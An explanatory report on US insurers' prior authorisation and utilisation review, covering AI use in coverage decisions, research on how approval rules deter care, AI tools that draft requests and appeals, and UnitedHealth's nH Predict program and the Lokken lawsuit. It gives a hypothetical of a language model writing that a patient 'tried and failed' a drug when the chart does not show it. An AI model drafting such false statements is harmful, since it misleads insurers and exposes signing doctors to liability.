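# Insurers' coverage algorithms, medical decisions and the liability of clinicians

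## How insurers decide what to cover, and who signs

In the United States, private insurers and public programmes check whether the care a doctor orders meets the terms of a patient's coverage, and they can refuse to pay if they find that it does not. Utilisation review is a check, by the insurer or a company working for it, of whether the care is necessary. Insurers long did this work with nurses, doctors and written criteria, but software now does part of it, from approving simple requests to predicting how long a patient will need a nursing bed. Patients have brought class actions over particular algorithms, arguing that nobody assessed their cases individually. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a survey by the health policy research organisation KFF, reported that those suits were still in the courts in May 2026.

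The disputes concern clinicians as much as software. A denial on medical grounds normally carries a clinician's name, and another clinician is usually treating the patient who goes without the care. Each clinician's fair share of responsibility depends on what they were able to decide.

### One request, from order to answer

An 80-year-old woman, for example, has had surgery for a broken hip and cannot yet manage at home. She has a Medicare Advantage plan, a private insurance plan that the US government pays to provide Medicare benefits. Her hospital doctor is the treating clinician, the professional who cares for her and proposes the treatment. The doctor orders a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where she would have nursing and physiotherapy. Such care after a hospital stay is called post-acute care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute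 Care* (2026) puts the average Medicare payment for a skilled nursing stay in 2023 at $16,000. In 2026, 95% of Medicare Advantage members are in plans that require prior authorisation for such stays, which means the insurer pays only if it has approved the care beforehand.

A nurse or care coordinator at the hospital usually sends the request, with codes for the diagnosis and the service and the notes that support them. At the insurer, a clerk or a program checks that the service needs approval and that the file is complete. If the file meets the insurer's written criteria, software or a nurse can approve the request. A nurse typically cannot deny a request, and one that she cannot approve goes to the reviewing physician, a doctor whom the insurer employs or contracts with, often under the title of medical director. This doctor may approve the request in full or in part (ten therapy sessions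 out of fourteen, say) or deny it, and signs any denial. The reviewing physician works from the file and ordinarily never meets the patient. The treating clinician can send more records or ask for a telephone call with the reviewer, which insurers call a peer-to-peer, but does not take part in the decision itself.

Federal rules restrict who can deny coverage more than who can approve it. In Medicare Advantage, a health care professional must review any denial based on medical necessity, and plans may not decide necessity with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. In Medicaid managed care, where private companies run the public programme for people with low incomes, only "an individual" with appropriate expertise may deny coverage. Neither set of rules requires a clinician for an approval. KFF notes that many insurers also pledged in 2025 that medical professionals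 would review denials involving clinical questions.

Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had seven calendar days to decide a standard prior authorization request, down from fourteen, and 72 hours to decide an urgent one. The largest insurers reported a median of about one day for standard requests in 2025, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The median doesn't show how long the slowest decisions took, and insurers don't have to publish the range.

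If the insurer approves the stay, it probably approves only some of the days at first. During the stay, the insurer or its contractor reads the patient's progress notes and decides whether to pay for more days. This is called concurrent review. A care coordinator on the insurer's side may also follow the case and propose a discharge date. When the facility sends its bill, the insurer can conduct a retrospective review, after which it may refuse to pay or pay less for care the patient has already had.

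The harm from a denial therefore depends on when the insurer issues it. A denial before care may mean that the patient never gets the treatment, since few people can pay for weeks of nursing themselves. A denial during care may mean that the patient leaves early. After care, the dispute is about money, and either the patient or the facility bears the loss.

### Medical necessity and the right to appeal

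Medical necessity is the standard in a plan or law that care must meet before the insurer will cover it. Medicare's statute requires care to be "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating an illness or injury, while private plans define the term in their own contracts. These definitions are too general to settle most cases, so insurers use detailed criteria. For the woman with the broken hip, the criteria might include how far she can walk and whether she needs a nurse every day. The insurers' trade association AHIP (2025) reports that plans base their prior authorisation programmes on clinical literature and professional guidelines, with advice from committees of clinical experts. AHIP is not a neutral source, but even with excellent criteria, someone must judge how they apply to a particular patient, and the treating clinician and the reviewing physician can disagree in good faith.

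Some refusals have nothing to do with necessity. The plan may exclude the service altogether, or the form may carry the wrong code.

A patient can appeal a denial, and her doctor can often do it for her. The appeal goes to the insurer first. In Medicare Advantage, if the insurer upholds its own denial, the case passes automatically to an independent reviewer. Further appeals go to an administrative law judge, then the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal court. Medicaid managed care has no automatic outside medical review, but a patient who loses the appeal to the plan can ask for a state hearing. People with private coverage can have a denial reviewed by a body independent of the plan, but only if they know to request it.

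### Four kinds of coverage

Traditional Medicare, the government-run insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, has seldom required prior authorisation. The exceptions are a few outpatient procedures, non-emergency ambulance journeys and certain equipment such as powered wheelchairs. In January 2026 Medicare began a trial in six states that extends the requirement to more services. In *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, Bair (2026) calls the trial AI-assisted because it combines software with human clinical review.

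Medicare Advantage now enrols more than half of all Medicare beneficiaries, and 99% of its members need prior authorisation for some services. The government pays these plans a set amount per member, so a plan keeps what it does not spend on care. That gives it a reason to cut waste, but also to refuse useful care. Since the 2024 plan year, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria, though they may add their own where those criteria are not fully established.

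Medicaid, a joint federal and state programme, pays for much of the country's long-term care at home. Federal Medicaid rules do not directly address automation in prior authorisation, but a state can write requirements for it into its contracts with managed care companies.

Most workers with coverage through an employer are in self-funded plans, where the employer pays the claims and hires an insurer or another administrator to process them. ERISA, the 1974 federal law on employee benefits, governs these plans. It generally exempts them from state insurance law and limits what a patient can recover from an insurer. It also requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but as of May 2026 the federal government had issued no guidance on what that means when software does part of the review.

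### Where software enters

In prior authorisation, insurers most often use algorithms to approve requests automatically. A program compares the request with the criteria and approves it if it meets them. Some programs apply fixed rules, while others learn from earlier cases. One insurer described a tool from the vendor Cohere that looks for patterns in requests that clinicians have already reviewed, estimates the probability that a new request meets the standard of necessity, and approves it if that probability is above a set threshold. Insurers told state regulators in 2025 that they expected to approve 80% of complete requests within minutes by 2027, up from about 20% at the time, according to *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025), a newsletter from the insurance broker Word & Brown.

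A tool that can only approve cases still determines which ones a person reviews, and denials come from those cases. Insurers also use software to select cases deliberately, for example by flagging costly claims or bills that look unusual and sending them to an examiner.

Other programs predict how long a patient will need care. In *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, LeadingAge, an association of nursing-care providers, objects to an algorithm that the contractor naviHealth uses to authorise nursing stays and set their length. Such a prediction mostly affects concurrent review, because it suggests a discharge date before anyone has seen how the patient recovers.

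Software for checking bills can be very simple. A claim pairs a procedure code with a diagnosis code, and the software looks up whether the insurer accepts that diagnosis as a reason for that procedure. If the pair is not on the list, the claim fails. Public programmes use scoring formulas to assess disabled people's needs. An assessor records what a person can and cannot do, and the formula turns the answers into a level of need or a number of hours of help at home.

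The newest tools are language models, which summarise medical records for reviewers and draft correspondence. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) worry that a summary may give the reviewing physician a preconceived answer along with the facts. The physician might then accept that answer with too little checking, a tendency called automation bias. This concern is plausible, but Mello and colleagues call concrete evidence on how well these tools work "scarce". At least one insurer monitors the timing of decisions for signs that its reviewers are relying too readily on AI.

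Doctors and patients have AI tools too. Hospitals use them to assemble coverage requests and choose billing codes, sometimes codes that pay more, and patients can use them to write appeals.

### How many insurers use AI

The fullest count of health insurers using AI comes from state regulators. Sixteen states required large health insurers to answer a questionnaire by January 2025, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) published the answers in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. Of 93 companies, 78 (84%) said they used AI somewhere in their health insurance business. That figure includes marketing and fraud detection, so it is a poor guide to the use of AI in coverage decisions. The answers from the 76 companies that sell individual policies are more useful.

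| Use of AI among 76 insurers in the individual market | Using, planning or exploring | Of these, in production |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a service needs prior authorisation | 26 | 7 |
| Reviewing requests for approval | 52 | 29 |
| Reviewing requests for denial | 9 | 4 |
| Utilisation management practices of any kind | 54 | 40 |
| Contracting with utilisation management vendors that use AI | 34 | 28 |

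Insurers offering employer coverage are also much more likely to use or consider AI for approving requests than for denying them. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) found that 45 of 66 insurers in the large-employer market were using or considering AI for approvals, and 5 for denials. The NAIC's own summary overstates the result when it says that 12% of companies "use" AI to deny requests, because five of the nine companies in that 12% were still at the research stage.

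These numbers call for some caution. They are nearly two years old, and the insurers reported them themselves, although the states agreed not to use the answers to judge compliance with the law, which removes one motive for slanting them. The answers are also partly inconsistent. Asked about the company as a whole, only 18 insurers said they had AI in production for prior authorisation, yet 29 reported it for approvals in the individual market alone.

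More importantly, the survey left out Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and self-funded employer plans, where many of the best-known disputes arose. It also left out programs that follow fixed steps to a predetermined result, because it defined AI as software that learns from data. A lookup table that rejects a claim because two codes do not match would probably not count as AI, so an insurer could truthfully report that it uses no AI for denials and still automate many of them.

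### How many requests, and how many denials

Medicare Advantage has the best public data. Insurers made 52.8 million prior authorisation determinations in 2024, about 1.7 per member, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). They approved 48.7 million in full and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in whole or in part. Traditional Medicare completed about 628,000 reviews in fiscal year 2024, roughly two per 100 beneficiaries. It denied 22.9% of them, but it requires prior authorisation for only a few services, several of which it chose because of past overuse.

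An insurer's overall denial rate is a poor guide to how strict it is. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests in 2024 and Elevance 4.2%. But Elevance handled three requests per member and UnitedHealth one, so each issued about 13 denials per hundred members. Centene, with many requests and a high denial rate, issued about 36. The 7.7% average also combines routine requests with contested ones, and insurers deny some kinds of post-acute care far more often.

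For 2025, KFF reports denial rates for standard requests of 12% in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid managed care and 18% in individual plans sold on the federal Marketplace. The Medicare Advantage figure isn't comparable with the earlier 7.7%, because the newer numbers cover only the largest insurers and weight them by membership instead of by requests. This gives more weight to a company like UnitedHealth, which has few requests per member and a high denial rate. No comparable public data exist for self-funded employer plans. Refusals after care are counted separately, and KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that insurers on HealthCare.gov denied 19% of in-network claims that year.

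Insurers may be receiving fewer prior authorisation requests. In April 2026 insurers' associations reported that their members had dropped 11% of prior authorisation requirements since June 2025, amounting to 6.5 million fewer authorisations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Insurers have cut prior auth requirements by 11%*.

Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those at least in part, or about 9% of all denials. The 80.7% overturn rate, which critics of insurers often quote, does not mean that four in five denials were wrong. People presumably appeal the cases they expect to win, and a reversal may follow because the doctor supplied a missing document. An insurer may also reverse a denial to keep the case from the independent reviewer, since a loss there hurts the plan's quality rating, as KFF points out. Nobody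 appealed the remaining 88.5% of denials, and the appeal figures cannot show how many of those were mistakes.

A liability sink is a person who bears legal liability for a system's output without real control over it. In coverage decisions, this might happen to the treating clinician, who remains responsible for a patient whose care the insurer will not fund, and to the reviewing physician, who signs a denial that software may have helped to prepare.

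## How the need for approval changes what doctors order

A doctor who knows that a drug needs approval can prescribe a different one. A patient who learns of the requirement at the pharmacy may go home without the drug and never tell the doctor. Neither event counts as a denial, because no reviewing physician has signed anything and the patient has nothing to appeal. Denial and overturn rates therefore miss part of the effect of prior authorisation, and economists have had to look for it in the treatment patients receive.

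### A natural experiment in Medicare drug plans

The best evidence comes from Medicare Part D, the drug coverage that private insurers provide on the government's behalf. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) uses records from 2007 to 2015 to compare patients whose plans required approval for a drug with those whose plans covered it without approval. A simple comparison would mislead, because people choose their plans, and someone who needs an expensive drug has good reason to avoid a plan that restricts it.

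Studying low-income beneficiaries was a way round this problem. Medicare pays their premiums up to a set amount, so several basic plans in each region cost them nothing. When a plan's premium rises above that amount, or the plan closes, Medicare moves its low-income members to another free plan at random unless they choose one themselves. In the study, 91% stayed in the plan Medicare had assigned. The free plans could differ a good deal in their coverage. Of the nine in New York in 2009, six covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and two of those required prior authorisation for it.

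Chance therefore largely decided which patients needed approval for Lipitor. Price could not explain a difference in use, since these patients pay almost nothing for any covered drug. For each drug, Brot and colleagues compared patients within the same region and year, and adjusted for how each plan treated competing drugs. They also checked that the groups had been alike beforehand, and found that the plan Medicare assigned did not predict a patient's age, race, illnesses or earlier drug use.

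Requiring approval for a drug kept 26.9% of the patients who would otherwise have taken it from doing so. About half of them took another drug of the same class, and the rest took no drug in that class.

Formal refusals can explain only some of this. Brot and colleagues could not observe the requests, so they took a reasonable rejection rate, 4%, from earlier research. At that rate, doctors would have made about 76 requests, of which insurers refused 3 and approved the 73 for patients who still got the drug. That leaves some 24 patients whose doctors never asked. Even at 15%, the highest rate they considered, doctors would never have asked for about half of the 27 patients who went without the drug. This arithmetic is rough, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument that prior authorisation matters little because insurers approve most requests.

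Many patients end up with nothing, even though the doctor could have prescribed a substitute. Brot and colleagues suspect that many of them learn of the approval requirement only at the pharmacy and do not go back to the doctor. They cite an industry survey in which 83% of requests for drug approval began only after a patient had run into the requirement.

Prior authorisation's estimated savings on drugs were large compared with the cost of the paperwork. Brot and colleagues simulated a ban on prior authorisation and estimated that it would raise drug spending by $96 per patient per year, or 3.6%, while saving about $10 in administrative costs. The $10 estimate is less certain because they took the cost of a request (about $22) from earlier studies. But prior authorisation still roughly broke even when they assumed $200 per request and a 15% rejection rate. Doctors' offices bear most of the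 paperwork cost, however, while the savings go mainly to those who pay for the drugs.

Whether patients were worse off is much less clear. Brot and colleagues valued the drugs that patients gave up by estimating what similar people would be willing to pay for them. They put the loss at $56 per patient per year if prior authorisation deterred the patients who valued the drugs least, and $207 if it deterred patients at random. The net saving was $86, so whether it outweighs the loss depends on which patients were deterred. The health data do not settle the question either, because the estimates are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in deaths to a 14% rise.

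These results concern prior authorisation itself, not AI, and date from years when doctors mostly sent the forms by fax. The study covers only drugs and only low-income Medicare patients. It is still useful for judging later disputes about software, because it suggests that some patients will lose care under any system that requires doctors to get approval first. A critic who blames an algorithm for lost care therefore has to show that more care was lost than the approval requirement alone would cause.

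### Which patients go without

Brot and colleagues found some signs that prior authorisation mainly stopped treatment that patients did not need, which would make the drop in use good news. Use fell less for classes of drugs with high expected benefits, such as anticoagulants and antipsychotics. Among deterred patients, those with five or more chronic conditions usually switched to a substitute, while most of those with no chronic conditions took nothing. But use fell more among older and non-white patients, and it is hard to see a medical reason for the racial difference.

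Alpert and Sun (2025), in *Managing Drug Use Through Administrative Burden*, tested the selection more directly. They studied drugs for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in Pennsylvania's Medicaid programme, where some plans require approval only above or below a certain age. A patient just under the cutoff may get a drug without approval while a slightly older patient in the same plan needs it. They compared patients on either side of these cutoffs and used plans without a cutoff to rule out other effects of age. Prior authorisation reduced use of the drugs by 14.7%, and patients who still got them waited 2.4 days longer on average.

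Alpert and Sun also obtained the plans' approval criteria through freedom of information requests. All the plans required a diagnosis of ADHD, so the researchers could separate patients who seemed to qualify from those who did not. Use fell by 24.2% among patients who did not seem to qualify, but it also fell by 17.6% among those who did. Because most users had a diagnosis, the patients who seemed to qualify accounted for about 81% of the total reduction. The same figures imply that they made up about 85% of users, so the approval requirement was poor at selecting the patients who did not seem to qualify.

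Billing records often omit diagnoses, so Alpert and Sun used a machine-learning model to predict which patients had one. Some plans also had other criteria, such as the failure of an earlier drug. Insurers may therefore have had legitimate grounds to refuse some patients who seemed to qualify. When Alpert and Sun defined the group more strictly, the effect was smaller but in the same direction.

The most informative result may be that patients' use fell by 17.2% where their doctor's most common plan also required approval, but by 8.1% where it did not. Medical need is unlikely to explain that gap. A more plausible explanation is that offices have limited staff time for forms, and some patients miss out when it runs short.

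### What doctors report

The American Medical Association (AMA), the doctors' national organisation, surveyed 1,000 practising doctors about prior authorisation in December 2025. Of these, 95% said it delays access to necessary care, 79% said patients abandon treatment because of it, and 26% said it has led to a serious adverse event, such as hospitalisation, permanent impairment or death. Six in ten were concerned that AI may raise denial rates further.

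These percentages count doctors, not patients. The 79% includes every doctor who answered "sometimes", "often" or "always", as West explains in *Prior Auth Still Adversely Affecting Physicians Despite Health Insurers’ Pledge*. In the AMA's previous survey, the corresponding figure was 82%, and most of those doctors had chosen "sometimes".

The question about serious harm is even less suited to measuring frequency. The AMA (2026) asked doctors whether the process had "ever" led to such an event for a patient in their care. The average respondent's practice completes 40 requests a week for that doctor's patients, or around 2,000 a year. A doctor who has seen one such event in a decade gives the same answer as a doctor who sees one every month, so the 26% of doctors who said yes cannot be converted into a rate per request or per patient.

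Other features push the answers in one direction. The AMA asked how often the process delays "necessary care", which assumes that the care was necessary. For the 2024 edition, it recruited only doctors who complete prior authorisations in a typical week, which makes sense for measuring workload but not for describing all doctors. The AMA is also an interested party because it runs a lobbying campaign to change prior authorisation, as the health policy news outlet Tradeoffs (2023) noted. Finally, doctors cannot observe what would have happened to the same patient without the delay.

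The doctors may still be right. Their reports of abandoned treatment fit the finding that about half of deterred Medicare patients took no drug in the class, and the Medicare study's estimates of health effects are too imprecise to rule out serious harm. The survey is a good reason to look for that harm in patient records. Delay is also an issue in Medicare's own trial of AI-assisted review, where investigators can check dates rather than rely on opinions.

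The result on AI is even weaker. Doctors said how concerned they were that AI "increases/will increase" denial rates, so their answers mix present experience with fear of the future. The share who were concerned has hardly changed from 61% a year earlier.

In the survey reported in Medical Economics' *Prior auth reform* (2026), 59% of doctors said they let denials stand because they expected to lose, 52% because they lacked staff time, and 49% because the patient could not wait. A doctor who does not appeal has therefore not necessarily accepted the insurer's judgement, even if the law requires doctors to contest refusals.

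### The case for review

Some critics want to abolish prior authorization. *Ban Prior Authorization* (Garden-Monheit and Freer, 2026) describes it as a strategy for raising profits by denying necessary care. The argument for keeping it starts from what economists call moral hazard. A fully insured patient and their doctor have little reason to ask whether an expensive drug is much better than a cheap one, because other people cover the cost through premiums and taxes.

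Prior authorisation can reduce low-value care in two ways. The form gives the insurer facts that only the doctor has, such as which drugs the patient has already tried. A completed form is also some evidence that the treatment matters, since doctors will presumably take more trouble over treatments that do. Insurers also require approval for safety reasons, which Brot and colleagues report is the case for nearly all generic drugs that need it.

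Insurers in the Medicare study seem to have taken some care in choosing which drugs needed approval. They concentrated on expensive branded drugs with few users, for which a little paperwork can prevent a large expense. Branded drugs without a generic equivalent cost about $56 a day, against $6 for generics. When Brot and colleagues simulated extending the requirement to every unrestricted drug, the paperwork cost more than it saved. Their evidence supports prior authorisation only for selected treatments.

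Brot and colleagues also cite research from outside drug coverage suggesting that checks on doctors and other providers can do more good than harm. This research covers approval for non-emergency ambulance rides, audits of hospital claims and monitoring of opioid prescriptions. By contrast, studies of paperwork that patients must complete themselves to get public benefits have tended to find that it screens out people with much to gain.

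A ban would therefore probably cost money, at least for drugs. UChicago Harris' *New Study Finds Medicare’s Prior Authorization Bureaucracy Produces Program Savings* (2023) quotes the study's lead author: "We can't just infer waste based on the presence of administrative costs." The case for a ban has to rest on harm to patients, where the evidence is unsettled, rather than on administrative costs.

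But a saving does not prove that the care was of low value, because an insurer also saves money when a patient abandons a drug that would have worked. Brot and colleagues note that an insurer may also restrict a drug to discourage its users from joining the plan, or in return for a rebate from a rival manufacturer. Insurers themselves have concluded that they can do without many approval requirements. UnitedHealthcare said it had cut those in its commercial plans by 20% and aimed to cut another 30%, according to *Physicians aren't buying payers' prior auth promise* in Becker's ASC Review. Political pressure may have contributed, but an insurer is unlikely to drop requirements it thinks are essential.

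### Software that writes requests and appeals

If hassle causes much of the loss, making the paperwork easier should reduce it, and there is plenty of room to do so. Henry reports in *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers’ prior authorization promises* that only 24% of doctors in the AMA's latest survey said their records system offers electronic prior authorisation for drugs, and that the telephone remains the most common method for medical services. Language models suit this work because they can search a patient's record for the diagnosis, earlier treatments and test results that an insurer wants, then draft a request or an appeal letter for the doctor to check.

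*AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) lists similar tools for patients, including Fight Health Insurance, which helps them write appeal letters for free, and Claimable, which charges about $40 per appeal. Drawing on an article in TIME, Unell also describes how a model can reuse a regulator's reasoning. If an insurer denies an MRI scan because the patient hasn't had an X-ray first, and a California regulator has already overturned such a denial, the model can put the regulator's wording into the new appeal.

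GetMyYes' *Health Insurance Appeal Help, Step by Step* offers a free plain-English summary of a denial letter and sells an appeal packet for $5 or $20. The patient must review and send the packet. ProPublica's *Claim File Helper*, a simpler tool, produces a letter asking the insurer for the notes and documents behind a denial. Those records can show a patient which point to contest. Some patients have found recordings in them of calls in which the insurer's staff introduced errors.

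There is little evidence that any of these tools changes the outcome. Many appeals succeed anyway, so a high success rate among users would not show that the tools work. A proper test would compare similar denials with and without the software. The most likely benefit is that more people would appeal. Unell cites a survey of more than 4,500 privately insured adults in which 21% said they or a relative had faced a denial in the past year, and only about half of those had appealed. Software could also help the many doctors who lack staff time for appeals. It cannot help a patient who leaves the pharmacy without the medication and never tells the doctor.

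Automating the letters may also have a drawback. If a program can write a persuasive request in seconds, insurers can no longer infer anything from the doctor's effort, and they may respond to the increase in requests by demanding more proof. The loss may be small, though. Brot and colleagues cite research on physical therapy which suggests that the benefits of review come largely from monitoring and not from the hassle. If that holds more widely, easier paperwork would mostly help patients who qualify, provided that the requests are accurate.

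### What the doctor's signature means

Insurers depend on doctors for that accuracy. A typical drug form, as Brot and colleagues describe it, contains yes-or-no questions about why the patient needs the restricted drug and what the patient has taken before, and the doctor generally has to support the answers with records. A doctor who signs the form vouches that the statements are true of this patient. In a letter of medical necessity, the doctor also vouches for the judgement that the patient needs this treatment and that the alternatives are unsuitable.

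A model might write that a patient "tried and failed" a cheaper drug when the chart shows only a prescription that the patient never filled. The statement would be false but would meet the insurer's criterion, and the reviewing physician, who works from the file, may have no way to notice the error. The doctor cannot pass responsibility for the statement to the software company, because the insurer asked the doctor to vouch for it. Where Medicare or Medicaid pays, the federal False Claims Act can also apply to material false statements that a person makes with reckless disregard for the truth, which might include signing a draft unread.

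Patients can send their own appeals without the doctor seeing them. But a supporting letter from the doctor can strengthen an appeal, and patients may well bring a draft of this letter written by their software. A doctor who signs the draft adopts every claim in it.

This responsibility is fairer than some others that clinicians bear, because the treating clinician knows the patient, has the chart and can correct the text or refuse to sign it. But doctors can use that control only if they have time to read, and those in a practice that completes 40 requests a week per doctor will feel some pressure to skim. Automation bias can affect a treating doctor who signs AI drafts as easily as a reviewing physician who reads AI summaries.

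## UnitedHealth's length-of-stay predictions for nursing patients

The contractor naviHealth has reviewed ongoing nursing stays for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans since July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. naviHealth's staff use nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their families have accused UnitedHealth of letting the program decide when coverage ends. UnitedHealth says doctors make every denial. Even if they do, the program can still affect how many patients lose coverage, and when.

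### What nH Predict estimates

nH Predict compares a new patient with similar patients from the past. The health news outlet STAT, which first investigated the program, reported that it matches them on details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. The database covers about six million patients, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry.

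UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing with sworn declarations from company executives, gives the fullest public description of the program's output. The program estimates how long the stay will last, how intensive the therapy will be, how much function the patient will regain, how much help the patient will need from a caregiver afterwards and how likely the patient is to return to hospital. It also shows where similar patients went when they left. naviHealth built the model only on stays in skilled nursing facilities and says it does not use the model for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals.

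The estimate is based on how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Some presumably left because they had recovered, and others because an insurer had stopped paying. If the second group is large, the estimate will be too short for patients with similar needs. This error could be hard to detect, because if naviHealth ends stays close to the predicted date and then adds those stays to its database, the predictions will look accurate whether or not the patients were ready to leave.

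### From admission to the end of coverage

Suppose the 80-year-old woman with the broken hip is a UnitedHealth member, and the insurer has approved her admission to a nursing facility. The numbers in this example are invented, but naviHealth's steps follow UnitedHealth's description.

naviHealth assigns her a care coordinator, who is a nurse or a therapist. The coordinator runs an nH Predict report, which estimates a stay of 17 days. She uses it to plan the discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety devices for the bathroom. She also uses it to help choose the date of the next coverage review, and picks day 14. UnitedHealth says that the coordinator is ultimately responsible for this schedule and sets it by her own clinical judgement.

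By day 14 the coordinator has collected the facility's notes. She can approve more days, but she cannot deny them. Medicare covers the stay only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get that care only in a skilled nursing facility. If the coordinator can't determine that the patient still qualifies, she refers the case to a medical director. The director, a physician, reads the file and concludes that a therapist could treat the patient at home three times a week.

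The facility then hands her a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, a standard form with the date coverage ends. Medicare rules require at least two days' warning. She can ask for a fast appeal, which in this situation goes straight to an independent reviewer instead of to the insurer first. The insurer has to give her a detailed explanation of its decision only if she appeals, so she must decide whether to appeal before seeing the full reasons.

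If the patient does not appeal, she probably goes home around day 17, as the program predicted. If she appeals and wins, coverage continues until a later review ends it. If she stays and loses the appeal, she pays for the extra days herself.

### How a review date can affect a denial

An insurer can end coverage during a stay only when it reviews the case, so the choice of review date matters even if the program has no part in the coverage decision.

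An early date does harm mainly because it leads to more reviews, and each review is another chance for a reviewer to make a mistake. If every review were accurate, the physician would see on day 14 that a patient who is still weak qualifies, and the coordinator would set another date. Frequent reviews would then simply end coverage soon after the need for it ended, which is the purpose of utilisation review. But suppose that a review wrongly ends coverage for one in ten patients who still qualify. A patient who faces one review before she recovers has a 10% chance of losing her coverage too soon. If she faces four, the chance is 34%, even though the criteria and the error rate of each review are the same.

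The prediction may also influence the coordinator. A coordinator who has read that similar patients leave after 17 days may take slow progress on day 16 as a sign that therapy has stopped helping, and refer the case. This is automation bias, and it occurs before any decision to deny coverage. The reviewing physician sees only the cases that coordinators refer, and can judge each one independently without knowing why it was referred at that point.

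Discharge planning can change the facts that the physician has to assess. Medicare's test depends partly on whether care outside the facility is practical, and such care becomes more practical once the coordinator has arranged for a nurse to visit. That is good for a patient who wants to go home and can manage there, but bad for one whose listed caregiver is a daughter who cannot lift her.

This does not have to work against patients. A coordinator who sees a long prediction could go three weeks without reviewing a patient. UnitedHealth Group also compares its reviews with the assessments that traditional Medicare requires in nursing facilities, the first by the eighth day. But the facilities carry out those assessments themselves, and Medicare uses them to set payment. The comparison shows that regular checks are normal, but not whether a predicted discharge date is a good basis for scheduling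 them.

Measuring the program's effect would require comparing similar patients whose reviews fell on different dates. UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after 2019, but it is impossible to tell from that increase how much was due to the program, because naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time as its software.

### STAT's reporting and UnitedHealth's reply

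Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT published their investigation in 2023. Their first article, listed with the nominated work on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, begins with Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer stopped paying. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth, but it also used naviHealth. The two dates match closely, but one case that reporters selected can't show how often this happened. Some matches would also be expected if the program predicts well, because many patients would be ready to leave at about the predicted time.

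Ross and Herman later reported a more important finding, that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. *Denied by AI*, STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, describes this target and reports that employees were under pressure to follow the predictions almost exactly or face termination. It also reports that UnitedHealth used secret rules to keep some patients, including people with cognitive impairment, from getting rehabilitation at all. The entry is STAT's own summary of its work, written to impress a jury, but the target came from naviHealth's internal documents, as Potter notes, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on employees' memories.

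One percent of a 17-day stay is about four hours. Nobody discharges patients that precisely, so the target must have applied to an average over many stays. A coordinator could have kept one patient for an extra week if others left early. That is less rigid than requiring every patient to leave on the predicted day, but it still gives staff a reason to worry about each long stay. The target would be hardest to meet when patients were sicker than earlier patients in the database, which is when coordinators would most need to depart from the prediction.

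UnitedHealth gave its account under oath in February 2026. Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, declared that about 1,500 care coordinators handle continued stays and about 460 other clinicians handle prior authorisation. They may approve care but not deny it. Andrea Vogler, who oversees the medical directors' training, said there are about 122 full-time-equivalent medical directors. They train for eight to twelve weeks and review each referred patient's clinical information individually. Neither executive said how many cases a physician reviews in a day or how long a review takes, so it is hard to judge how independent those reviews can be.

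UnitedHealth's lawyers claimed more than its witnesses did. They told the court that the medical directors deny care "without relying on nH Predict" and have never relied on it to deny prior authorisation, and they cited Druga's declaration for both points. In the paragraphs they cite, Druga swore that naviHealth does not use the program to deny care and that only physicians make denials, but not that the physicians never relied on its reports. She also said that from 2019, when a reviewer referred a request for nursing care to a medical director, the reviewer also ran an nH Predict report, which the director could have seen. naviHealth ended this practice in May 2023. Druga gave no reason, but the change came two months after STAT's first article and a month after Medicare published stricter rules on coverage criteria.

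STAT's and UnitedHealth's accounts conflict less than they seem to. STAT described pressure on coordinators over the length of stays, mostly up to 2023, while UnitedHealth's executives described who may sign a denial, mostly as of 2026. Coordinators could have worked to a 1% target and referred patients near the predicted date while physicians made every denial, as UnitedHealth says.

Accounts conflict over whether coordinators were free to depart from the prediction. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth allege that the company disciplined or dismissed those who did, and UnitedHealth denies it. The company offered evidence that it does not pay medical directors according to how many requests they deny. That evidence is useful, but the alleged pressure was on the coordinators, and UnitedHealth resisted handing over their performance criteria, arguing that coordinators do not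 deny requests.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days. According to Potter, his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action that patients and families filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

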